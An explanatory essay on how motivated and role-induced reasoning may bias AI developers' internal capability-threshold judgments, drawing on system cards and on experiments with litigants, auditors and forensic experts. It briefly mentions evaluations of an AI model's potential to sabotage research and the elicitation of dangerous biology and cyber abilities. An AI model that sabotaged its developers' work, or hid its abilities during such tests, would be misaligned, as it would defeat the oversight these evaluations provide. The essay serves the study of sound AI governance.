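# Motivated Reasoning in Unrecorded AI Capability Judgments under Commercial Pressure

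## Threshold decisions and motivated reasoning

Developers of the most capable AI models set capability thresholds for their own models in advance. These are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards, such as being able to help a novice build a known biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems without human help. Before releasing a new model, the developer tests it and makes a threshold decision, which is a judgment about whether the model is above or below each threshold. If the developer judges the model to be below every threshold, the launch can go ahead as planned. A model judged to be above one can face extra security, restrictions on users or even a halt to development.

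The people who decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold work for the company that wants to sell it. This mattered little while models were weak, because they failed tests far easier than anything a threshold describes. Stronger models pass those tests, and the evidence may then support either verdict, so people with a stake in one of them have to choose. Psychologists have spent decades studying motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence so that the conclusion they want seems better supported than it is, usually without noticing. It is an open question whether this biases decisions toward finding that models are below the threshold, and outsiders would find it hard to answer because the deciders often leave no reasons that anyone else could check.

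### How Anthropic and OpenAI decide

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the company's assessment procedure. (A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, tests and safeguards.) Testing starts during training, when Anthropic's Bio, Cyber and Takeoff Intel teams evaluate several snapshots of the model, including "helpful-only" versions without the safety training that would make it refuse dangerous requests. The teams use the highest score from any snapshot in the assessment and write up their findings in a Capabilities Report. A separate internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, reviews and criticises the report. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for the company's safety policy, and the chief executive then receive both the report and the criticism and make the decision.

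The ruling on Opus 4.6 depended on two thresholds. A model crosses AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It crosses CBRN-4 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) if it would substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic found the model below both thresholds. It also repeated a warning from its previous system card that a confident rule-out was getting harder. A rule-out is an argument that a model lacks the ability a threshold describes, usually because it fails easier tests.

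At OpenAI, the central body is the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every covered model goes through automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance that suggest the model may have reached a dangerous level. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the group, which can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive". A deep dive may involve experts trying to get dangerous help from the model, laboratory studies, or work by outside evaluators. The group's findings are recommendations that OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects, and the board's Safety and Security Committee provides oversight.

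*Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* pointed out in April 2025 that the framework does not name the group's members, who are OpenAI staff. Under the framework's first version, from December 2023, the chief executive appointed them for one-year terms (*OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*). OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). The same month, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

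Nearly everyone with a say in these procedures has a conflict of interest. Both companies depend on revenue from released models and on investors who expect that revenue to grow, and their employees commonly hold equity that rises with the company's value. The conflict need not be financial. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that he had no equity in the company, but a chief executive still loses ground to rivals when a launch is late, and a research team waits longer to see its work in use. OpenAI also asks the Safety Advisory Group to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

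Some incentives favor caution. A disaster traced to a released model could ruin its developer, and a good many people in these companies took their jobs because they fear one. But the gains from a launch arrive within weeks and go to the company, whereas most of the harm from a missed danger would fall later, if at all, and on strangers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in late 2026 that California's attorney general had alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. That is a plaintiff's claim about a whole company, and it is weak evidence about any single threshold decision.

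### Where discretion enters

Discretion is the freedom that rules and evidence leave a judge to reach either verdict. How much discretion a judge has depends on what the tests can show. Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A rule-out test is easier than the threshold, so a model that fails it must be below the threshold, but a model that passes may be on either side. Rule-in tests are harder, and passing one is evidence of dangerous ability, but not conclusive evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide by "considering the totality of the evidence".

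This is logically sound (a student who passes the entrance exam has not earned the degree), but it constrains the verdict in only one direction. A low enough score requires the verdict "below", but no score requires the verdict "above". As models improve, their scores therefore move out of the range where the rules bind the judge and into the range where the judge has discretion. Similarly, at OpenAI a score above an indicative threshold informs the finding, which also rests on "holistic judgment".

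On AI R&D-4, Opus 4.6 roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic could simply have ruled out the threshold, so Anthropic based its finding mainly on impressions of the model's work on long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. On CBRN-4, the automated biology tests were largely saturated, meaning the model scored too high for them to rule anything out, so Anthropic relied on human trials and expert probing instead. It admitted that this result was less clear than it would like.

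In one of those trials, Anthropic asked PhD-level experts to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus with the model's help, and it counted critical failures out of a possible 18. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. After further analysis and talks with experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which makes the warning harder to trigger. Anthropic disclosed the change and explained that the new threshold better matches the obstacles people meet in a real laboratory. Participants who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, which is above both thresholds, but an average of 3 would have triggered the warning under the old threshold and not under the new one. The result is also hard to compare with the previous model's, because that model's users averaged 5.6 failures but had four days for the task, while the Opus 4.6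 group had three.

Elicitation, the effort to get a model to show its full ability in a test, also leaves room for motivated reasoning. On one automated research test, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold (software that gives a model tools and organises its work) as with Anthropic's standard one. A tester who stops early gets a lower score and cannot know how much lower, so a shortened testing period makes a finding that the model is below the threshold more likely, even if everyone is honest.

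The form of a question can matter as much. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI's model o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. OpenAI had used a version with one correct option per question. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to pick every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation for the harder format only after OpenAI's report had come out, so the episode is no sign of bad faith. But it suggests that a defensible choice, whatever the reason for it, can easily hide a gain in ability.

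Company policies do little to limit this discretion. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most of the developers qualify their most important steps, including pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who could veto a release. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. These scores measure only written policies, however, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy.

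### What goes unwritten

A judgment is unrecorded if nobody has written down its reasons in a form that another person could check. It can be unrecorded even when the test scores and the verdict are on file. Anthropic's procedure produces a Capabilities Report and feedback on it, and OpenAI promises to document the Safety Advisory Group's decision and reasoning. But the step from the evidence to the verdict tends to be missing: how likely the deciders thought it was that the model was above the threshold, which results they discounted and why, and what result would have changed their minds.

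Secrecy is a separate problem from the lack of a record. If OpenAI's board can read the group's full reasoning and the public cannot, the judgment is still recorded, because someone with access could check it. Outsiders are no better off at first, since OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise what it publishes. But a regulator or court can later demand a document, and can do much less about an impression nobody wrote down.

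Reed and colleagues used a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests to compare three 2025 reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None gave full details of elicitation. None specified concretely what evidence would have led to a different conclusion, though Anthropic published a threshold score for each test and OpenAI sets such thresholds internally. The sample is small and skewed towards more open companies, because they chose ones whose reporting was already among the most detailed. They also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time.

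The Opus 4.6 system card supports that impression in places. In a creative-biology trial with 20 PhD biologists, Anthropic registered in advance that a result would be alarming only if the group using the model had a significant advantage and at least some participants fully succeeded at the task. The group with the model scored about twice as high as the group with only the internet, but the graders did not broadly judge any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. Readers can follow and dispute that inference, but they can't do the same with "qualitative impressions" of how the model handles long tasks. Alignment Stress Testing's criticism has no section of its own in the card.

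OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before the company continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. A full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation, remains an aspiration. OpenAI has also agreed to give four outside organisations deep access to its internal models and systems, although the assignments that ITPro lists concern alignment, monitoring and debugging rather than threshold decisions.

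### How a wish gets into a judgment

Ziva Kunda, a social psychologist, gave the standard account in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. On Kunda's account, people with directional goals still try to be rational, and they reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that a neutral observer might accept. Their goal affects which facts they look up or remember, which rules of inference they apply and how hard they test what they find. Because each of these steps feels like ordinary thinking, they believe their conclusion is objective.

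If Kunda is right, motivated reasoning can affect a judgment only when the evidence is ambiguous. A competent tester won't conclude that a model is harmless if it easily passes every rule-in test, however much they want to, and they need no motivation to reach that conclusion if the model fails the easy tests. We should expect bias when a model's results fall between these two cases.

Peter Ditto and David Lopez observed one of these steps in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). They told students that a saliva test would show whether they had an enzyme deficiency that put them at risk of pancreatic disease. The deficiency was made up, and the test strip was ordinary yellow paper that never changed colour. Each student dipped a strip in their own saliva, watched it for a colour change, and sealed it in an envelope once they thought the result was complete. A strip that stayed yellow was bad news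 for students who had been told that a healthy person's strip turns green, and good news for those who had been told that green meant deficiency.

Students who got an unfavourable result waited roughly half a minute longer before accepting it than students who got a favourable one. About half of them also retested themselves, for example by dipping the strip again, compared with fewer than one in five of the students with a favourable result. They rated the test as less accurate and cited more irregularities in their recent lives that might have affected the result.

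This is asymmetric scrutiny, which means checking unwelcome evidence harder than welcome evidence. The bias lay in when people stopped checking. Nobody in the experiment lied or misread the strip, and each extra check was sensible by itself. A testing team could show the same bias if it looked for leaked answers or a lenient grader after a high score on a weapons-related test, but didn't ask whether the elicitation was poor after a low one. Every fault it found might be real, and the corrected scores would still be too low on average. Anthropic's practice of carrying forward the highest score from any snapshot works against this, at least where a score exists.

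Christopher Hsee's work on "elastic justification", in two papers of 1995 and 1996, helps explain when people's wishes sway their decisions. Hsee distinguished the factors that a person may properly use in a decision from tempting factors that they may not. His subjects gave in to the tempting factor more often when the value of the proper factor was uncertain, or "elastic". Uncertainty lets a person settle on whichever part of the range suits the tempting option and then cite only the proper factor. Suppose a manager must hire the candidate with the better exam result but would like to hire a friend. If the friend scored 75 and the rival 80, the rival gets the job. If the manager knows only that the friend would have scored between 65 and 90, they can easily settle on an estimate of 82. In a threshold decision, the launch date is the tempting factor, and the model's ability, known only within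 a range, is the proper one.

### Moving the cutoff and moving the probability

A convenient finding of "below" need not come from motivated reasoning. Some simple arithmetic helps to keep the possibilities apart. Let p be the probability that the model is above the threshold. Let C be the cost of a needless safeguard, and L the loss from a missed danger. Treating the model as above wastes C if the model is in fact below, for an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Treating it as below incurs L if the model is in fact above, for an expected cost of p × L. The safeguard is the cheaper choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

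treat as above if p > C/(C + L)

With C = 1 and L = 9 the cutoff is 1/10, so a developer should act as though the model were above whenever the probability exceeds 10%. (The formula assumes that the safeguard works and that there is only one to choose. It will do for the purpose.)

Now take a model for which a fair reading of the evidence gives p = 15%. The figures are invented.

| Who decides | Probability believed | Cutoff applied | Finding |
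|---|---|---|---|
| A fair judge with C = 1, L = 9 | 15% | 10% | Above |
| A cost-weigher who puts C at 3 | 15% | 25% | Below |
| A motivated reasoner | 8% | 10% | Below |
| A liar | 15%, but reports 8% | 10% | Below |
| A judge who makes an honest error | 8% this time, perhaps 22% the next | 10% | Below this time |

Weighing costs changes the cutoff, while motivated reasoning changes p, the probability estimate compared with it. A liar makes a false report despite having an accurate belief, whereas a motivated reasoner believes what they report. Honest errors also change p, but over many decisions they raise it about as often as they lower it. Four of the five cases look the same to an outside observer.

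The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Companies can weigh consequences openly. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, says publicly what it is doing, and stays more protective than the rival. Some people worry that this clause could encourage a race to the bottom, but it does not change the estimate of what the model can do. Clear-headed people with a conflict of interest may also weigh consequences selfishly. If a company counts only the part of L that it would bear itself, say 2 instead of 9, its cutoff rises from 10% to 33%.

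Fixing the cutoff in advance therefore solves only half the problem, because once nobody can move C/(C + L), pressure to change the decision shifts to the estimate of p. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, discuss numerical limits on acceptable risk, such as the US aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. They write that such limits may "prevent motivated reasoning" about how much risk is acceptable, but may also reward artificially low estimates of the risk.

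Another solution is to make the safeguard less burdensome, since a low C reduces the cutoff until the exact value of p hardly matters. Anthropic did something like this for AI R&D-4. It found Opus 4.6 below the threshold but still prepared a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, to the standard required for a model above the threshold, so as not to depend on a difficult and subjective assessment. This option is much less attractive when a safeguard is very expensive or delays a launch.

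### The Bayesian objection

Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised a difficulty for much of this research in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020). In a common kind of study, supporters of rival parties judge the same piece of evidence differently, each side favouring what suits it, and researchers usually conclude that party loyalty biases their reasoning. But supporters of rival parties also start out with different beliefs, and someone with firm prior beliefs who follows the rules of probability exactly will be suspicious of evidence that contradicts those beliefs. In such studies, what people want to be true is tied to what they already believe, so the results cannot show which of the two caused the difference in judgment.

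The same point applies to AI developers. By Bayes' rule, the odds on a hypothesis after a piece of evidence are the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a test result is three times as probable from a model above the threshold as from one below. An outside critic who starts with a 10% probability that the model is above the threshold ends at 25%. An engineer who has watched the model fail at long projects for months, and so starts at 2%, ends at about 6%. With a cutoff of 10%, the critic judges the model to be above the threshold and the engineer judges it to be below. Neither has made a mistake, and the engineer may even know more than the critic.

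The objection also applies to Ditto and Lopez's experiment. Their students presumably felt healthy, so a sign of disease was more surprising than a sign of health, as well as less welcome, and surprising results deserve a second look. The experiment establishes that people check unwelcome results more carefully, but it is weaker evidence that they do so because the results are unwelcome.

One way to distinguish motivated reasoning from a low prior belief is to have the deciders write down, before the results come in, their probability p that the model is above the threshold and how each possible result would change it. Suppose an engineer who puts p at 2% agrees beforehand that a certain score would triple the odds, then sees that score and decides the test was flawed. Prior belief no longer explains the change unless the flaw would have come to light whatever the score. Timing is also informative,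 because a rival's announcement of a launch date is no reason to lower an estimate of what a model can do. Over a long enough run, about one in twenty of the models that a company puts at 5% should turn out to have been above the threshold. If it is one in five, the estimates were too low, although this alone does not prove that motivated reasoning was the cause.

All of these checks need recorded judgments, and none fully rules out the possibility that the engineer's 2% itself came from months of wanting the project to succeed. Only random assignment avoids this problem. If an experimenter gives people the same evidence and randomly decides which verdict will benefit them, the groups have the same prior beliefs on average, and a difference between their verdicts has to come from the stake. Experimenters have done this with auditors, though nobody can do it with the chief executive of an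 AI company.

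## Experiments on auditors and others assigned to one side

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), pairs of people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a car driver after a road accident. One person in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both knew they had the same testimony. Before negotiating, each guessed what the judge in the case had awarded and earned a dollar if the guess was within $5,000. The pair then had half an hour to agree on a payment. Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in experimental money, which converted to real dollars at 10,000 to one. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

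Both sides therefore had good reasons to predict the judge accurately. Yet *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that, across the experiments with this case, plaintiffs on average predicted an award almost twice as large as defendants did. The experimenters had assigned roles at random, so different prior beliefs cannot explain the gap.

### Learning the role after reading

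Pairs who disagreed widely about what the judge would award were also less likely to settle. A stubborn person might both predict a favourable award and bargain hard, so this alone does not show that the disagreement caused the failure to settle. The 1995 experiment addressed this by varying when people learned their role. Some pairs learned it before they read the file. Others learned it just before the negotiation, after they had read the file and predicted the award.

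In the second group, predictions could differ by side only through chance, and the gap was less than half as wide as in the first group. The settlement results are more informative because, by the time they bargained, everyone knew their role and had the same money at stake. More than a quarter of the pairs who knew their sides when they read the file failed to settle, compared with fewer than one in ten of the others.

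The two groups bargained differently, which suggests that a stake biases people while they read the evidence and decide which parts of it matter, not only when they make a decision. Autor's (2006) lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* give the hypothesis behind the design: it is easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate once you have made it. The second group had also committed to a written number, which may have protected them as much as the neutral reading did. AI developers' staff have neither protection by default. They know who employs them, and usually roughly when the launch is due, before they see the first test result.

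Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles before reading again settled less often, and people's tendency to weigh the legal arguments in their own favour accounted statistically for the whole effect. But the effect was much smaller than the original one, and a Bayesian analysis that combined the old and new evidence assigned most of the credibility to no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still judge the replication a success. A more cautious reading is that it reproduced the direction of the original effect but not its size, so the 1995 figures are not a sound basis for estimating how far a stake would shift a judgment elsewhere.

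Later experiments on advice support the idea that timing matters. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo and colleagues had advisers choose which of two investments to recommend to a client, with a commission attached to one. Advisers who heard about the commission before comparing the investments recommended that option more often than advisers who compared them first. In 2023, Saccardo and Marta Serra-Garcia reported experiments with over 9,000 participants, some of whom could choose the order (*Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*). About 30% preferred conditions that made it harder to distort their own beliefs, and more than 40% preferred conditions that made it easier, even at a cost. Some people therefore seem to know that they are about to fool themselves, which complicates the usual view that nobody notices this bias.

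### Law students in a mock trial

The accident experiments had people play litigants with money to win or lose. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested whether merely arguing for a side was enough to bias people's judgment. Over six semesters, 391 students at two leading American law schools took part in mock Supreme Court hearings about an insider-trading case. In each group of three, one student argued for the government, one argued for the defendant, and one played a judge. Each student then predicted, in an anonymous survey, who would win.

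About half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with a fifth of those who had argued against it and 40% of the judges. Most of the students had received the materials and their role no more than 40 minutes earlier. One class had five days with the case and showed a gap of about the same size.

This is stronger evidence than the replication gives for the accident case. The gap appeared in all six semesters, even though the participants were trained to see both sides of a legal argument. But they had no money at stake, and they had just spent ten minutes or more arguing aloud, which a testing team at an AI company does not normally do before it reads its results.

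A gap between two groups also doesn't show which of them is biased. Spamann points out that one side's lawyers might be accurate while the other side's are too hopeful, or both might err in the same direction by different amounts. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter needs an answer from someone who has no side.

### Payment for accurate private estimates

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) put 112 people in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same report about E-Settle, an online dispute resolution firm whose price the buyer and seller were going to negotiate. The buyer and seller each stated publicly what the firm was worth, and then their agents endorsed that figure or suggested changes. The benchmark was a separate valuation of $14 million by eight professors of accounting and finance.

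Each agent also wrote a second valuation, which only the experimenter would see and which could not affect the client. The instructions asked for the agent's true belief, as impartially as possible, and promised $3 if the valuation came within $3 million of the experts' figure. The sellers' agents still valued E-Settle at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

An agent who believed the firm was worth $14 million but publicly said $18 million to please a seller, like the liar in the earlier table, should have dropped the exaggeration in the private report. The client would never see that report, and the truth paid better. The agents' private figures were still biased, so they probably believed them.

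Three dollars may have been too little to make people think the valuation through again, which could explain why sincere people failed to correct themselves. It explains less well why liars would have kept lying, since they already had the honest number in mind and only needed to write it down.

The agents' bets also suggest that they didn't know their valuations were slanted, since people who knew would be unlikely to bet on their accuracy. Agents could double their bonus to $6 by accepting a narrower target, within $1.5 million of the experts' valuation. In a follow-up experiment with another 112 people, 57% of the agents took the bet, but only 25% of the agents' valuations were that accurate.

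Moore and colleagues raise a harder objection themselves. The agents had just made public recommendations, and they may have felt bound to stay consistent with them even in private. The paper replies that working professionals would feel this pressure still more. That may be true, but it supports applying the result to real firms and does not show that the private figures were sincere. The betting evidence is better evidence of sincerity, though people can also talk themselves into a figure after publishing it. Their belief would then be sincere when measured, but it would have come from defending a position rather than from a biased first reading.

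When the experimenters asked, agents admitted to some bias but badly underestimated it. Sellers' agents thought their role had raised their valuation by $0.9 million on average, and buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered it by $0.1 million. These estimates add up to about $1 million, but the two groups' valuations differed by nearly $8 million. An AI evaluator who says "I know I have a stake, and I have allowed for it" may be telling the truth but have allowed for only a fraction of the bias.

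### Money or loyalty

The experiment also varied how the agents were paid. Some received a flat $9, some shared in their client's result, and some depended on the client to reward them afterwards with further business. The form of payment affected their public statements. Agents who hoped for further business endorsed the client's figure only 17% of the time, compared with about half in the other groups, and when they proposed a change, they usually suggested a more extreme figure. The form of payment made no significant difference to the private valuations. Agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing from a high or low price, were also biased.

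In the follow-up experiment, everyone received the flat $9. Some agents chatted with their clients for a few minutes first, and others never met them. This made no significant difference either. The private valuations again followed the role, with averages of $16.5 million and $11.3 million, so having a client to serve seems to have been enough to shift them.

Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning" for this reason. Other experiments have found that the bias persists after people leave the role and no longer have a motive to distort anything. Someone who has searched a file for arguments on one side will remember those arguments first, whatever they now want to be true. On this view, the wish or the instruction starts the bias, and ordinary memory maintains it.

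If money causes the bias, an AI company could remove it by giving the decision to staff without equity. But if the cause is working for one side, a salaried safety researcher with no shares could be as biased as the chief executive. The evidence for this second explanation is limited because the pay experiment had only 56 agents across six combinations of role and pay, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of money.

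### Professional auditors

Moore and colleagues also tested people whose profession demands impartiality. They recruited 139 auditors, with an average of five years' experience, from one of the four largest American accounting firms. Nine later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five short cases in which the accounting rules were unclear. In one, a sporting-goods chain had sold lifetime memberships and counted all the fees as income in the first year. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor considering buying a stake in the company.

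Auditors in the first group approved the company's accounts in 29% of cases, compared with 21% in the second group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.037). For 25 decisions, that means about two extra approvals. The auditors also estimated the correct figures, and the two groups' estimates differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither age nor experience affected the results.

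This evidence is modest because the cases were hypothetical and deliberately difficult, and because, without a neutral group, the experiment cannot show whether the company's auditors were too lenient or the investor's too strict. But the manipulation was also very weak. There was no real client, nobody's fee depended on the answer, and nobody had to defend a decision. The auditors were also on their guard. They had all recently left Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

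The auditors' task also resembles a threshold decision more closely than a price negotiation does. A real auditor decides whether the accounts a client proposes are acceptable, and rarely values a company from scratch. Similarly, an AI company usually has a planned launch and a draft argument that the model is below the threshold, and the people deciding have to accept or reject that argument.

### From experiments to AI staff

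Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, with only a few dollars at stake. Staff at AI companies may hold equity worth far more than their salary, and they know their subject far better than an MBA student knows accident law. It is unclear whether higher stakes or greater expertise makes the bias larger or smaller.

Larger stakes increase both the temptation to favor one's own side and the reasons to be right. Moore and colleagues' experiments included no punishment for fraud, which they call perhaps the most serious limit on applying their results. They doubt that the opposing incentives cancel out, because immediate and vivid rewards sway judgment more than distant and uncertain penalties. No experiment on auditors or litigants has used stakes close to the size of a large equity holding, so applying these findings to stakes that large is an extrapolation.

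Expertise could help if experts learned from their mistakes. Babcock and colleagues argue that litigants seldom do, because a party would have to lose many times before it blamed its own judgment rather than an unfair judge. An AI company gets even less feedback. If it wrongly finds a model to be below a threshold, it may learn of the mistake only when someone does harm that the missing safeguard would have prevented, and perhaps not even then.

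Field evidence on experienced people is harder to interpret. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, in which each side listed as comparable the districts that favoured its own case. These were experienced negotiators with real stakes, but as Autor notes, they may have answered strategically. Spamann cites similar results for practising lawyers, who overrate their own side's chances in their actual cases. But lawyers can partly choose whom they represent, and may take cases they already believe in. AI researchers also choose their employer, and may likewise join one they already believe in.

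Assigned roles may also bias some AI staff in the other direction. A red team's job is to find dangerous abilities, and if roles bias people as easily as these experiments suggest, its members could come to overrate what they find. The same could happen to an internal critic such as Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team. This would usefully offset the opposite bias if both sides had equal influence, but the critics work for the same company, and the people who make the final decision are responsible for its business as well as its safety.

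AI staff may also spend years at one company, whereas participants in an experiment may hold a role for only 40 minutes. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposes a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. Years at one company give such a process time to work. However, Spamann's five-day class was no more biased than the others, so experiments give no good reason to assume that the bias keeps growing.

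### Warnings, counterarguments and disclosure

Telling people about the bias did not clearly reduce it. In one version of the accident experiment, the experimenters explained the bias to participants beforehand, and neither the gap in predictions nor the settlement rate changed. Participants expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think that they themselves were immune. Spamann showed half the students in two semesters a message saying that they had been advocates and should now answer as "a neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points with the message and 31 without it, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect.

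A more specific instruction worked much better. Babcock and colleagues gave the accident case to 98 MBA students and asked half of them to list the weaknesses in their own side's case before predicting the award:

| | Ordinary instructions | Own weaknesses listed |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the sides' predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |

Considering the opposite case has reduced other biases too, such as overconfidence. But the students' instructions also said that plaintiffs usually expect too much and defendants too little, so some may have adjusted their number in the direction suggested. Spamann adds that lawyers weigh arguments for a living and the law students were still biased. The benefit may come specifically from having to write down the points against your own side. In a threshold decision, the people who favour "below" would write out the best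 reasons to think the model is above the threshold before they settle on a probability. A critical memo from another team is a different exercise, because the deciders can scrutinise it more harshly than evidence that suits them.

Disclosing a conflict of interest is a more common remedy, and it can make advice worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants saw a jar of coins briefly and from a distance, then guessed its value with help from an adviser who had examined it closely. When advisers earned more if the participant guessed accurately, they suggested about $16 on average. When they earned more if the participant guessed high, they suggested about $20, and when the participant would also be told of this incentive, about $24. Participants who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers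 had added.

Cain and colleagues suggest that disclosure encouraged the advisers to exaggerate, partly to offset the discount they expected listeners to apply and partly because they felt that listeners had been fairly warned. The first motive is a deliberate strategy, so the experiment concerns liars at least as much as sincere believers. *Nothing to Declare* (2014), by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, later found that disclosure helped when advisers could avoid the conflict of interest, because more of them did so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. An outside evaluator can avoid a conflict by refusing payment from an AI company, but the company's chief executive has no such option. Outsiders already know that the company wants to sell its model, but they can't see the evidence well enough to know how much to discount the verdict.

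## Forensic experts scoring the same files for prosecution or defence

The experiments on auditors and litigants used deliberately unclear cases, so they can't show whether people with more discretion are also more biased. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), by Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini, Lucy Guarnera and Katrina Rufino, comes closer. In their experiment, practising forensic psychologists and psychiatrists assessed the same sex offenders with two instruments, one of which requires much more judgment from the scorer. The employer and the pay were the same for both instruments.

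Some American states can ask a court to confine a sex offender after his prison sentence ends, on the ground that he is likely to reoffend. These cases often depend on two psychologists, one for each side, who have read much the same records. Murrie and Boccaccini found that experts in Texas trials tended to give offenders scores that favoured the side paying them, which they call adversarial allegiance. In a study of 23 trials, the two sides' scores differed by about one standard deviation.

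But lawyers choose their experts, and a prosecutor has good reason to hire a psychologist known to give high scores. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) point out in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* that court records alone can't distinguish this kind of selection from a change in the expert's opinion after hiring. To separate the two, the researchers had to assign experts to sides at random.

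### A day's work for one side

The researchers emailed forensic experts around the country and offered them free training if they would return a few weeks later to score case files for an out-of-state "justice system" at $100 a file. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 experts from 15 states took the two-day training and 108 returned.

A retired lawyer then spent 15 minutes explaining the job. He told half the experts that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013) describes his two scripts. As a prosecutor, he said that his office brought to trial only a select group of offenders who were more likely than others to reoffend. As a defence lawyer, he said that not every sex offender posed a high risk. In both roles, he hinted that the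 experts could get more work if the consultation went well.

Everyone then scored the same three offenders from real files with the names removed. At least some of the experts also scored a fourth file, about a man with very few psychopathic traits. Only four of the 108 experts saw through the deception, and the researchers discarded their data.

### Judging charm and counting convictions

The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) has 20 items, each worth up to two points, and a score of 30 out of 40 is the usual cutoff for psychopathy. Some items concern recorded behaviour, but others require the scorer to judge, for example, whether a man is glib or superficially charming. The Static-99R estimates the risk of another sexual offence from ten facts, such as the offender's age, his earlier convictions and whether any victim was a stranger. The scorer mostly looks these up and adds the points,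 to a maximum of 12.

The PCL-R still constrains its users considerably, because they score set items using a manual. In research settings, two experts who score the same person come within two points of each other 92% of the time. An overall impression of what a person or an AI model can do has no items or scoring manual.

*An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) gives a range of effect sizes for each instrument. The effect sizes are in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within a group. The last row of the table converts d into a probability, which would be 50% with no bias, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

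| | PCL-R | Static-99R |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer's main task | Judging traits | Counting recorded facts |
| Effect size (d) | 0.55 to 0.85, where significant | 0.14 to 0.42 |
| Chance that a random prosecution expert scores higher than a random defence expert | 65% to 73% | 54% to 62% |

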